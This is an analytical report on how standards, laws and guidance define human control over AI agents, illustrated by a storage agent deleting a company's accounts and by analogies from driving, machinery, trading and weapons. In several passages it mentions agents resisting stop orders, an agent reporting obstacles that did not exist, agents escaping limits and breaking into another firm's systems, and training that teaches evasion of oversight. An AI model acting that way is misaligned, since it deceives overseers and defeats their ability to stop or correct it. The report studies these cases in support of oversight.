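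TS 8200 has the most useful definitions of control, but nobody certifies against it, and the best-established certificate covers the organisation, not the agent. A buyer who wanted the storage agent independently checked against those definitions would have to write that into the contract themselves, perhaps by taking the definition of a safe state from TS 8200 and asking an AIUC-1 auditor to test whether the agent meets it.

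### Long chains and agents that resist

None of the documents deals well with agents that delegate work to other agents. TS 8200 describes how control passes between controllers, but its two conditions cover only a single system and its controller. Suppose ten agents form a chain in which each can control the next and relays 99% of stop orders. An order must pass through nine handovers to reach the last agent, so it would get there only about 91% of the time (0.99^9), even though every agent might have passed its own test.

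Nannini and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 42105 does not provide for assessing such compound systems as a whole. None of the headings in prEN 18229-3 mentions agents or chains of actions. Nannini and colleagues argue that the European standard will have to address agents and chains of actions anyway, because the AI Act requires effective oversight even when no person sees the intermediate results. But nobody has a validated way to check whether oversight is adequate across a whole chain, so the standard would contain a requirement that assessors could not yet test. An organisation's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not cover other firms' agents, and an AIUC-1 certificate for the first agent in a chain would not establish that the tenth agent can stop.

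TS 8200 defines an "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which a system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions. The causes it lists include lost communication, limited resources and security problems. The list is open-ended, but all its examples concern a system that is unable to obey. A storage agent that resisted an order to stop by finishing the deletion through another program would be able to obey, so on a literal reading it might not be out of control.

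The two conditions for controllability are more useful. When GPT-6 Astra reported obstacles that did not exist, it gave its overseers false information about its state. An assessor could treat that as a failure of the first condition if the overseers depended on the model's own reports. If they relied on independent logs, the system might still pass. TS 8200 also treats uncertain states as unsafe, so an engineer who can't verify an agent's account of what it is doing should not assume that the system is safe.

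The other documents deal with resistance only indirectly. The intervention functions in prEN 18229-3 would be of little use if they only sent the agent a request it could ignore. Nannini and colleagues conclude that oversight must consist of external constraints, because training by rewards can teach agents to evade oversight. AIUC-1's adversarial tests could reveal some resistance, but they are designed to check whether outsiders can hijack an agent and may not show whether it obeys its own operator.

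An assessor could test for this by replacing the storage agent's usual model with one instructed to keep deleting after any order to stop, and then pressing the button. A mechanism that only sent the model a message would fail, while one that cancelled all of the agent's credentials would pass.

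## What do laws and government guidance require?

A buyer can write a definition of a safe state into a contract, but only a law can impose one on a supplier who refuses. The main laws on controlling AI systems apply to organisations that supply or use AI in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, and to developers of the most capable models. The storage company is in neither group. Several governments have published guidance specifically for agents, which is much more relevant to the company but isn't legally binding.

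### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out how people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. The EU's amendments of July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 at the earliest but did not change the wording, as the European Commission's *Article 14* shows.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that "natural persons", meaning humans, can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This is stricter than TS 8200, which allows the controller to be another AI system.

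Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, under foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. A company that loses its old accounts mainly loses money, so the supplier of the storage agent could argue that such a loss falls outside this purpose even if the rest of the article applied.

Paragraph 3 divides the work of oversight between provider and deployer. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the storage agent, the provider might build the pause button and leave the company to decide who responds to alarms. A provider could also try to leave too much to the deployer, since telling customers in a manual to review deletions carefully costs less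 than building in a recovery period. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable those people to do.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What it could mean for the storage agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The engineer knows that the agent judges files by their date of last use, and gets an alert if deletions rise sharply. |
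| Remain aware of automation bias | Training and the approval screen warn the engineer against trusting the agent too readily. |
| Interpret the output correctly | Each request shows whether another copy of the files exists. |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The engineer can reject a deletion or restore a folder. |
| Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure | The engineer can pause the agent without leaving any file incomplete. |

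These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate" and concern what the overseer is able to do. A provider could therefore comply by giving the engineer a fair chance to catch a harmful deletion, even if the engineer then missed it. The duty on automation bias is particularly weak. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and making them aware of the bias might not have helped much.

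The ability to reverse an output could be much more valuable, because the provider would have to build in a recovery period. But the text reads "disregard, override or reverse", so a provider might argue that letting someone reject a deletion beforehand is enough.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of false matches. If the second person trusts the first, the figure stays at 20%, so the rule's protection depends heavily on the two people checking separately.

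EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. These are among the areas where a false match can do the most harm. The article has no equivalent rule for irreversible actions by other systems.

Providers of most high-risk systems will assess their own compliance and keep technical documentation as evidence. National market surveillance authorities can demand the documents, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. They advise providers to start with a full list of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A list like this could also help the storage company,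 although Article 14 doesn't require one.

### Which agents are high-risk

The AI Act has no separate category for agents, but its definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover them, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* An agent is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for a listed use in one of eight areas, such as employment, education or law enforcement.

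The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, explain how to apply this test. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The storage agent comes closest to the area of critical infrastructure, which includes cloud computing services. But the European Commission's draft would count an AI system in this area as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and is meant for an operator that a member state has formally identified as critical. The draft excludes systems that only improve efficiency or cut costs, which is all the storage agent does. For example, a system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre would count as high-risk, but one that predicts the load on a network would not.

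Even an AI system designed to protect the accounts from deletion would probably fall outside the category, because losing data is not physical damage. The classification is therefore a poor guide to how much harm an agent could do to the business that uses it.

The draft is stricter about agents that fall within a listed use. Suppose a recruitment product uses one agent to collect applications, a second to summarise them and a third to rank the candidates. The Commission would assess the three together, so the supplier could not avoid the rules by splitting the work into harmless-looking steps. A component that only converted file formats might remain exempt if it were separable and did not influence the ranking.

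Adding a human approver would not take the product out of the category either. A provider may claim an exemption for a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and human involvement can help show that the task qualifies, but it is not enough by itself. If it were, suppliers could avoid the duty to provide effective oversight by promising minimal oversight. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* notes that a provider claiming the exemption must document its assessment before selling the system and must still register the system in an EU database.

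The passage on marketing may matter most to suppliers of agents. If a supplier presents an agent as suitable for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service would not help if the advertising suggested otherwise. Many general office agents could be high-risk on this reading, because an agent that can handle any document can also sort job applications.

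Customers can also change an agent's classification. If the storage company told its agent to rank the applicants in its personnel folder, it would be using the agent for a new, high-risk purpose and could take on the legal duties of a provider. The company's main task under the AI Act is therefore to make sure the agent is used only for storage.

### Rules for the most capable models

The developer of the model behind the storage agent may have separate duties. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can also designate other models, and it notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

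The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives these developers a way to show that they comply. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to write a framework for managing severe risks, report on each model before release and report serious incidents. Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The others are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Signing is optional, and Meta refused in 2025, but developers that refuse must still satisfy the Act in some other way.

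California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties: publishing a safety framework, publishing a report before releasing a new model, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reporting critical safety incidents.

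New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that its obligations for large models lacked "adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed an amended version that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

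| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Developers of frontier models, especially those with high revenue | Much the same developers, if their models are developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Since when | August 2025 for the underlying duties | January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
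| Evidence | A framework and model reports for the Commission | A public framework, public model reports, and summaries of risk assessments for the state | A public framework, disclosures and incident reports |
| Who checks | The Commission's AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the attorney general can sue | The Department of Financial Services |

The penalties differ greatly. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which would be $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue.

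Both states' laws cover developers' internal use of their own models. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that in California, the safety framework must explain how the company governs its own use of frontier models. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from that use. This matters because several of the agents that escaped their limits in 2026 were in internal tests. The EU covers internal use less directly, because the AI Act's duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the market. The Act's preamble exempts some purely internal uses of ordinary models, but would keep the duties for models with systemic risk.

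The definitions in California's SB 53 leave out most of the incidents in the news. Under the statute, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

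Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, so OpenAI could argue that neither category required it to report the break-in. The case for requiring a report of the false tip to the Philadelphia police would be even weaker. A developer must report a qualifying incident within 15 days in California, while New York will allow only 72 hours.

All three regimes let developers set most of their own safety requirements. The RAISE Act, for instance, requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Polk. These duties turn voluntary promises into ones that a regulator can enforce, but they may also discourage precise promises. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that staff will pause a suspicious run within 30 minutes, while a competitor promises only that staff will respond appropriately.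 If both take 45 minutes, the first has broken its framework and the second probably hasn't, although their customers had the same protection.

Publication should help limit this problem, because customers and researchers can see which frameworks are vague. New York's Department of Financial Services might go further and specify what a framework must contain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the department will have broad power to make rules as well as enforce them.

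None of these three regimes would require the storage company to do anything, but it could read the model developer's published reports before choosing an agent.

### Singapore's four triggers for approval

Singapore launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on January 22, 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. The framework is for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. Following it is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

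Version 1.5, from May, takes account of comments from more than 60 companies. In it, IMDA suggests four kinds of situation in which an agent should wait for a person's approval.

| Trigger | IMDA's examples | The storage agent |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Editing sensitive data, or an action that could create legal liability | Changing anything in the finance archive |
| Irreversibility | Permanent deletion, payments and sending messages | Deleting a backup folder for good |
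| Unusual behaviour | Opening a database outside the agent's work, or choosing a delivery route twice the usual length | Deleting ten times as many files as on a normal day |
| The user's own limits | Purchases above an amount that the user sets | Any deletion in a folder that the engineer has marked |

Deleting the accounts would set off the first two triggers and possibly the third. This overlap is useful because a company might misjudge the value of a folder but still recognise that deletion is permanent. The trigger for unusual behaviour is harder to apply because the company has no record of the agent's normal behaviour when it first runs it.

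IMDA leaves open how long an approval lasts. One of its examples is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which can read files without permission. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or command. If the storage agent worked this way and deleted 50 folders each working day, one approval could authorise about 12,500 deletions in a year. CodeBuddy does ask again when an approved command looks suspicious, but that depends on the software recognising the danger.

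IMDA also wants companies to check their overseers, for example by measuring how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. An engineer who approves 50 permanent deletions in two minutes spends 2.4 seconds on each, far too little time to check whether another copy exists. IMDA treats a low rejection rate as a possible sign of careless approval. But like the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, a low rejection rate is hard to interpret unless the company also plants some harmful requests.

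IMDA suggests requiring a written justification for the highest-risk approvals. It also suggests preventing people from giving an agent more access than they have themselves. For example, an engineer who cannot delete the finance archive could not authorise an agent to delete it.

One of its case studies goes further. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the largest total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks each action against these limits and blocks anything outside them. The storage company could similarly issue a credential for Monday's run that let the agent open only certain folders and capped how much data it could delete.

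A company that followed IMDA's framework closely would have a register of its agents, written approval rules, test results and audits of its overseers. But it wouldn't have to show them to anyone, and IMDA sets no acceptable level for rejection rates or response times.

### Advice from the security agencies

On May 1, 2026, six government cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States issued joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is more cautious than Singapore's framework. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

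One of its examples closely resembles the storage agent. A company gives an agent wide access to its files so that the agent can install software updates. Someone inside the company asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and deleting the logs destroys records that an investigator might need. The agent's permissions allowed the deletion, even though the person asking had no authority to order it.

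To prevent this, the agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. They also want human approval before an agent deletes critical records or takes other actions where a mistake would have serious consequences. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. This would rule out agents at level 4 of Feng and colleagues' scale that decide for themselves when an action is important enough to ask about.

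The rule works well if the company can list dangerous actions in advance. For example, the storage company could require consent for every permanent deletion. It would struggle more with an action that is harmless in most folders and disastrous in one, because somebody would have to identify that folder first.

The agencies would also have the company:

- give the agent its own identity, and issue credentials for high-impact actions only when it needs them;
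- keep the agent from changing its own permissions or writing to its logs;
- start with little autonomy and add more only after continued evaluation;
- prepare a way to return to a known good state if the agent behaves unexpectedly.

On a strict reading, the company should not use the agent on its finance archive. It could still let the agent sort temporary files, or use a fixed, non-AI rule to move old backups to cheaper storage. These options would save less money, but the company would probably keep its accounts. The agencies suggest considering such alternatives, and advise putting reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency until standards and tests mature.

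This caution has drawbacks that the agencies don't try to measure. Many businesses buy agents for work that involves sensitive data, and a company that considers the advice unrealistic may ignore the useful parts as well. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) nevertheless repeated the advice to individuals in August, after an incident involving an agent.

Australia has separate guidance for its own public bodies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* calls for kill switches, rollback and secure decommissioning that can restore the last known safe state. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* describes the addendum as best-practice guidance that leaves the existing requirements of the government's AI technical standard in force.

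The international network of government AI safety institutes has concentrated on testing. At its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, members issued a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, and in 2025 they ran a joint agent-testing exercise. This work could help assessors in different countries use similar methods, but neither the statement nor the exercise created duties for companies that use agents.

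### What NIST adds

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, before agents were common. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "govern" and "map", an organisation assigns responsibility for overseeing an AI system and documents how the oversight works. Under "measure", it tests the system. Under "manage", it prepares a way to override or switch off the system if it does not perform as intended, and decides who may do so.

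The storage company could use the framework to discover that nobody was responsible for the pause button. But the framework sets no minimum standard for that button, and NIST doesn't certify organisations that follow it. The framework is voluntary, though laws can give it some legal effect. For example, a Texas law that took effect in January 2026 can protect a company from liability if the company finds a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's framework for generative AI or a similar one.

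NIST's planned security controls for agents would be more specific. In August 2025 it proposed a series of "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. One would cover single agents and another systems of several agents. US federal agencies must already apply controls from the catalogue to their information systems, so the overlays could have more influence on government buyers than the voluntary framework does. Private companies could choose to use them or write them into contracts.

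The existing catalogue includes an optional control that requires two people to authorise the deletion of backups, which is almost exactly what the storage company needs. An overlay for agents could make clear that the agent does not count as one of the two, and that the engineer who wants to cut the bill by Friday should not be the only person who checks the request.

### Laws that apply whoever deletes the files

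The laws most likely to apply to the storage company do not mention agents. Many countries require businesses to keep accounting records for a fixed period, which in Germany is up to ten years. Deleting the only copy of those records before the period ends is unlawful even if the engineer approved it, and the company can't excuse itself by blaming the software.

Old accounts also tend to contain the names of customers and employees. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, accidentally destroying such personal data is a breach. The company must report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The company must also have security suited to the risk, including, where appropriate, the ability to restore access to personal data promptly after an incident. For this company, the GDPR comes closer to requiring a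 backup than the AI Act does.

These laws also show that a 30-day recovery period can be too short. The auditor asked for the accounts three months after the agent deleted them, and the recoverable copy would have been gone by then. It would be safer for the storage system to lock the folder until the legal retention period ends, so that neither the agent nor the engineer can delete it.

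## What do cars, machinery, trading and weapons show about agreeing on control?

The storage company's strongest legal protection comes from rules written without AI agents in mind. Older fields may also show how people reach agreement on how to control automatic systems. Carmakers share a vocabulary for describing that control, machine builders share standards, and trading firms must follow detailed rules. But governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and still have no binding agreement on how much control people must keep.

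### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an association of engineers, published its levels of driving automation, known as J3016, in 2014. Rival scales existed then, as they do for AI agents today. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), replaced its own scale with SAE's in 2016.

| Level | What the system does | Who must respond if something goes wrong |
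|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help at most | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver, who watches the road throughout |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, who watches the road throughout |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | A person who must be ready to take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | The system |
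| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a human driver could | The system |

SAE calls the "certain conditions" the operational design domain. They can include places, speeds, weather and times of day. A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 4 car must be able to reach one by itself, whereas a Level 3 car may leave that to the person.

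J3016 doesn't say how well a car must drive, so regulators have to set that separately. For example, a UN regulation from 2020 normally gives the driver of a Level 3 lane-keeping system at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. A feature's level depends on what the manufacturer designed it to do. In 2020 Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that its feature for city streets was Level 2, which kept the feature outside the state's rules for autonomous vehicles. Suppliers of AI agents could choose a convenient level in the same way, even if everyone used one scale.

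### Waymo's freeway ban

In California, a company needs the DMV's permission to run driverless cars in a particular operating domain. The DMV approved a larger domain for the robotaxi company Waymo on November 21, 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. A second state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, approved the safety plan for the larger domain in August 2026, according to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

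By then Waymo's cars had already driven past signs for closed ramps and into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* describes six such events in April 2026. Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

The corrections did not fully work. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. The DMV has no authority outside California (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), but Waymo also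 suspended freeway rides in other cities, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

Waymo's service included freeways, but a road crew can close part of a freeway overnight. A car can easily respect a boundary on a map by checking its position, but it can respect one that depends on conditions only if it recognises those conditions. The freeway ban gave the cars a boundary they could check on a map, so they no longer had to recognise freeway closures.

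Stopping isn't always safe either. A stopped car is usually safe on a quiet street, but it may be in danger in a fast freeway lane or endanger road workers. Reaching a minimal risk condition therefore still requires the car to select where to stop.

Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction zones, and Potter reports its claim of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That claim could be true overall even if the cars were still dangerous to road workers. The DMV could act before anyone was hurt because it controlled the permit and could point to repeated failures that anyone could see.

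### Stopping a machine

Machine builders have agreed in more detail on how to stop a machine. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires a control that is always available, works with a single action and overrides the machine's other functions. Once someone has used it, the machine must stay stopped until a person resets the control by hand, and the reset alone must not restart the machine. An agent that resumed its deletions as soon as an alarm cleared would break this rule.

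IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop. The storage agent could have an equivalent of each.

| Stop category | What happens to the machine | Equivalent for the storage agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off at once. | The company cancels the agent's credentials immediately, even halfway through a file. |
| 1 | The machine uses power to stop under control, and then the power goes off. | The software finishes or undoes the current move, and then cancels the credentials. |
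| 2 | The machine stops under control, and the power stays on. | The software pauses the agent but leaves its credentials active. |

Cutting power at once can be dangerous. A crane that lifts scrap metal with an electromagnet would drop its load. A heavy saw blade might take 60 seconds to coast to rest if the power is cut, but only five to stop with a powered brake. But a controlled stop depends on the control system still working. If the storage agent's software has a fault, it might never finish undoing the current move.

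An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because category 2 leaves power available for an unexpected movement. The designer chooses between the two after assessing the machine's risks. Machine builders have agreed on a short list of options and a way of choosing, without having to agree that one is always best.

ISO 13850 also sets a minimum reliability for the emergency stop, equivalent to fewer than about three dangerous failures per million hours, or one in 38 years of continuous operation. Engineers can estimate such figures from long records of how often switches and relays fail, but nobody has comparable records for the behaviour of language models.

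EU law requires an emergency stop on most machines, with exceptions where one wouldn't reduce the risk. A manufacturer that follows the harmonised versions of these standards is presumed to comply with the law and can sell one design throughout the EU. The manufacturer still has to fit guards and other protection, because ISO 13850 treats the emergency stop as a backup. Similarly, a stop button on the storage agent would be a poor reason to give it wider credentials.

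### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In electronic trading, regulators imposed controls on firms without waiting for them to agree. Some brokers used to let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them first. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with access to a market to check orders before they reach it. The checks must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must also control the checks itself, so a customer can't switch them off.

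The rule had applied for about a year when Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US stocks, nearly collapsed. In late July 2012 its staff installed new trading software on seven servers but missed an eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which was still on the eighth server. That function should have stopped once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the filled shares.

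From 8:01 a.m. on August 1, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on the old function there too.

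In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and the company lost over $460 million. Investors had to rescue it within days, and it merged with a competitor the next year. In 2013 the SEC fined it $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares ended up, but no automatic control enforced it. In 45 minutes, the company built up about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. The total was $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million a second on average. If the positions had grown at a steady pace, an automatic block at that limit would have stopped the trading in the first second.

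Since January 2018, the EU's rules on algorithmic trading under MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, have required firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any market. Firms must also know which program and which trader, desk or client is behind each order. Their monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem, compared with OpenAI's goal of 30 minutes for its research agents. Trading firms can raise alerts this quickly partly because prices, quantities and limits are all numbers.

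A kill switch cannot reverse trades that have gone through. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would still have owned many unwanted shares. Limits that block orders beforehand avoid this, but Knight's case shows that a rule requiring them is not enough unless someone tests that they work.

### "Meaningful human control"

The same question is more serious for autonomous weapons. States that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on especially harmful weapons, agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They held three expert meetings between 2014 and 2016 and then set up a formal group of government experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

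The campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Almost everyone can support it, but states disagree about what makes control meaningful. Suppose an officer switches on a system that shoots down incoming missiles over a small area for an hour. The system picks each target because no person could react in time. One state might say the officer has meaningful control because the area and time are limited. Another might say nobody has meaningful control because no person chose the targets.

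According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the expert group asked states whether people could exercise control indirectly, before a system selects and attacks a target. A state that accepts indirect control can keep many weapons that a state rejecting it would ban.

The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer can exercise judgment before launching a weapon that nobody can recall, whereas "control" suggests that someone can still influence the weapon after launch. The word "appropriate" also lets the amount of judgment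 vary with the weapon and the situation.

The directive is stricter about procedure. It requires realistic testing and senior review of certain weapons, and a weapon that cannot complete an attack within its intended time and area must stop or request an operator's input. But a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon system.

Other governments and alliances use different words again. The Cove, an Australian Army website, sets several of them side by side.

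| Source | What people must keep |
|---|---|
| United States, Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| United Kingdom, 2024 policy | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| United Kingdom, wider doctrine | "Meaningful human control", through "context-appropriate human involvement" |
| NATO principles | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
| UN draft, December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
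| UN expert group, September 2026 | "Control and human judgment" |

The December wording comes from the GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the draft that the expert group revised over three years. The last change altered the word order, so "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Greece preferred the earlier order and accepted the new one only because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations.

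American practice may also be changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, describes future systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. The Pentagon said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum in June ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days.

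### Where the weapons talks stand

The expert group adopted its report by consensus in early September 2026. The report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and attack a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This is close to the American definition, so states have made progress in defining what they are discussing.

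In some cases, the description still leaves unclear what counts as part of the weapon. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the looser final wording might cover any sensor or program in a network that could contribute to an attack. A firm whose agent passes information to another firm's agent would face a similar question about where its system ends.

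In another United Nations transcript, the chair also explained that a particular formation counts as a specific group of targets if military personnel have identified it. If the system itself picks the objects within a category, the group is not specific and the weapon still counts as autonomous. The same distinction would be useful when people approve an agent's actions. An engineer who approves deleting 41 named folders has chosen them, while one who approves deleting "unused backups" has left the choice to the agent.

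States agreed much less on what control requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross supported provisions in the August draft that required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and linked them to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks (ICRC, 2026). The final report left these provisions out. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text. Human Rights Watch (2026) also wanted to keep two fairly concrete measures from a late draft: only a human should be able to change a weapon's targets and mission, and people should be able to deactivate it.

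Some states accepted the wording but interpreted it in their own way. Türkiye said that references to control and human judgment created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria warned that differing national approaches could undermine international law.

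The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that states at the November review conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. A treaty remains possible, because the expert group will recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. The month before, 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a call to negotiate an instrument, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

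That is about 84% of the UN's members, enough to pass an ISO ballot easily. But the CCW works by consensus, so a few states can block what most want. The vote also overstates how much states agree, because it is easier to support a negotiation than a definition of control.

### Why three fields got further

Cars, machinery and trading had several advantages that the weapons talks lack.

| | Cars, machinery and trading | Autonomous weapons |
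|---|---|---|
| Power over entry | Regulators can restrict a permit, keep a machine off the market or punish a broker. | No authority stands above the states that build the weapons. |
| Measurable failures | Crashes, injuries and trading losses leave evidence, often within minutes. | Armies keep much of the evidence secret, and enemies dispute the rest. |
| A recognisable safe state | The car or machine has stopped safely, or the firm has no open orders and limited holdings. | A weapon that doesn't fire spares bystanders but may expose soldiers to attack. |
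| Gains from agreement | Manufacturers can sell one design widely, and trading firms are safer from one another's errors. | Leading military powers may expect to gain more from their freedom to build. |

The gains also depend on being able to check what others do. An inspector can test a machine's stop button, but a state could promise to keep a person in control of its drones and then remove that person with a software update that no rival would see. The weapons talks therefore resemble a prisoner's dilemma, whereas a shared emergency-stop standard benefits a manufacturer even if its rivals ignore it.

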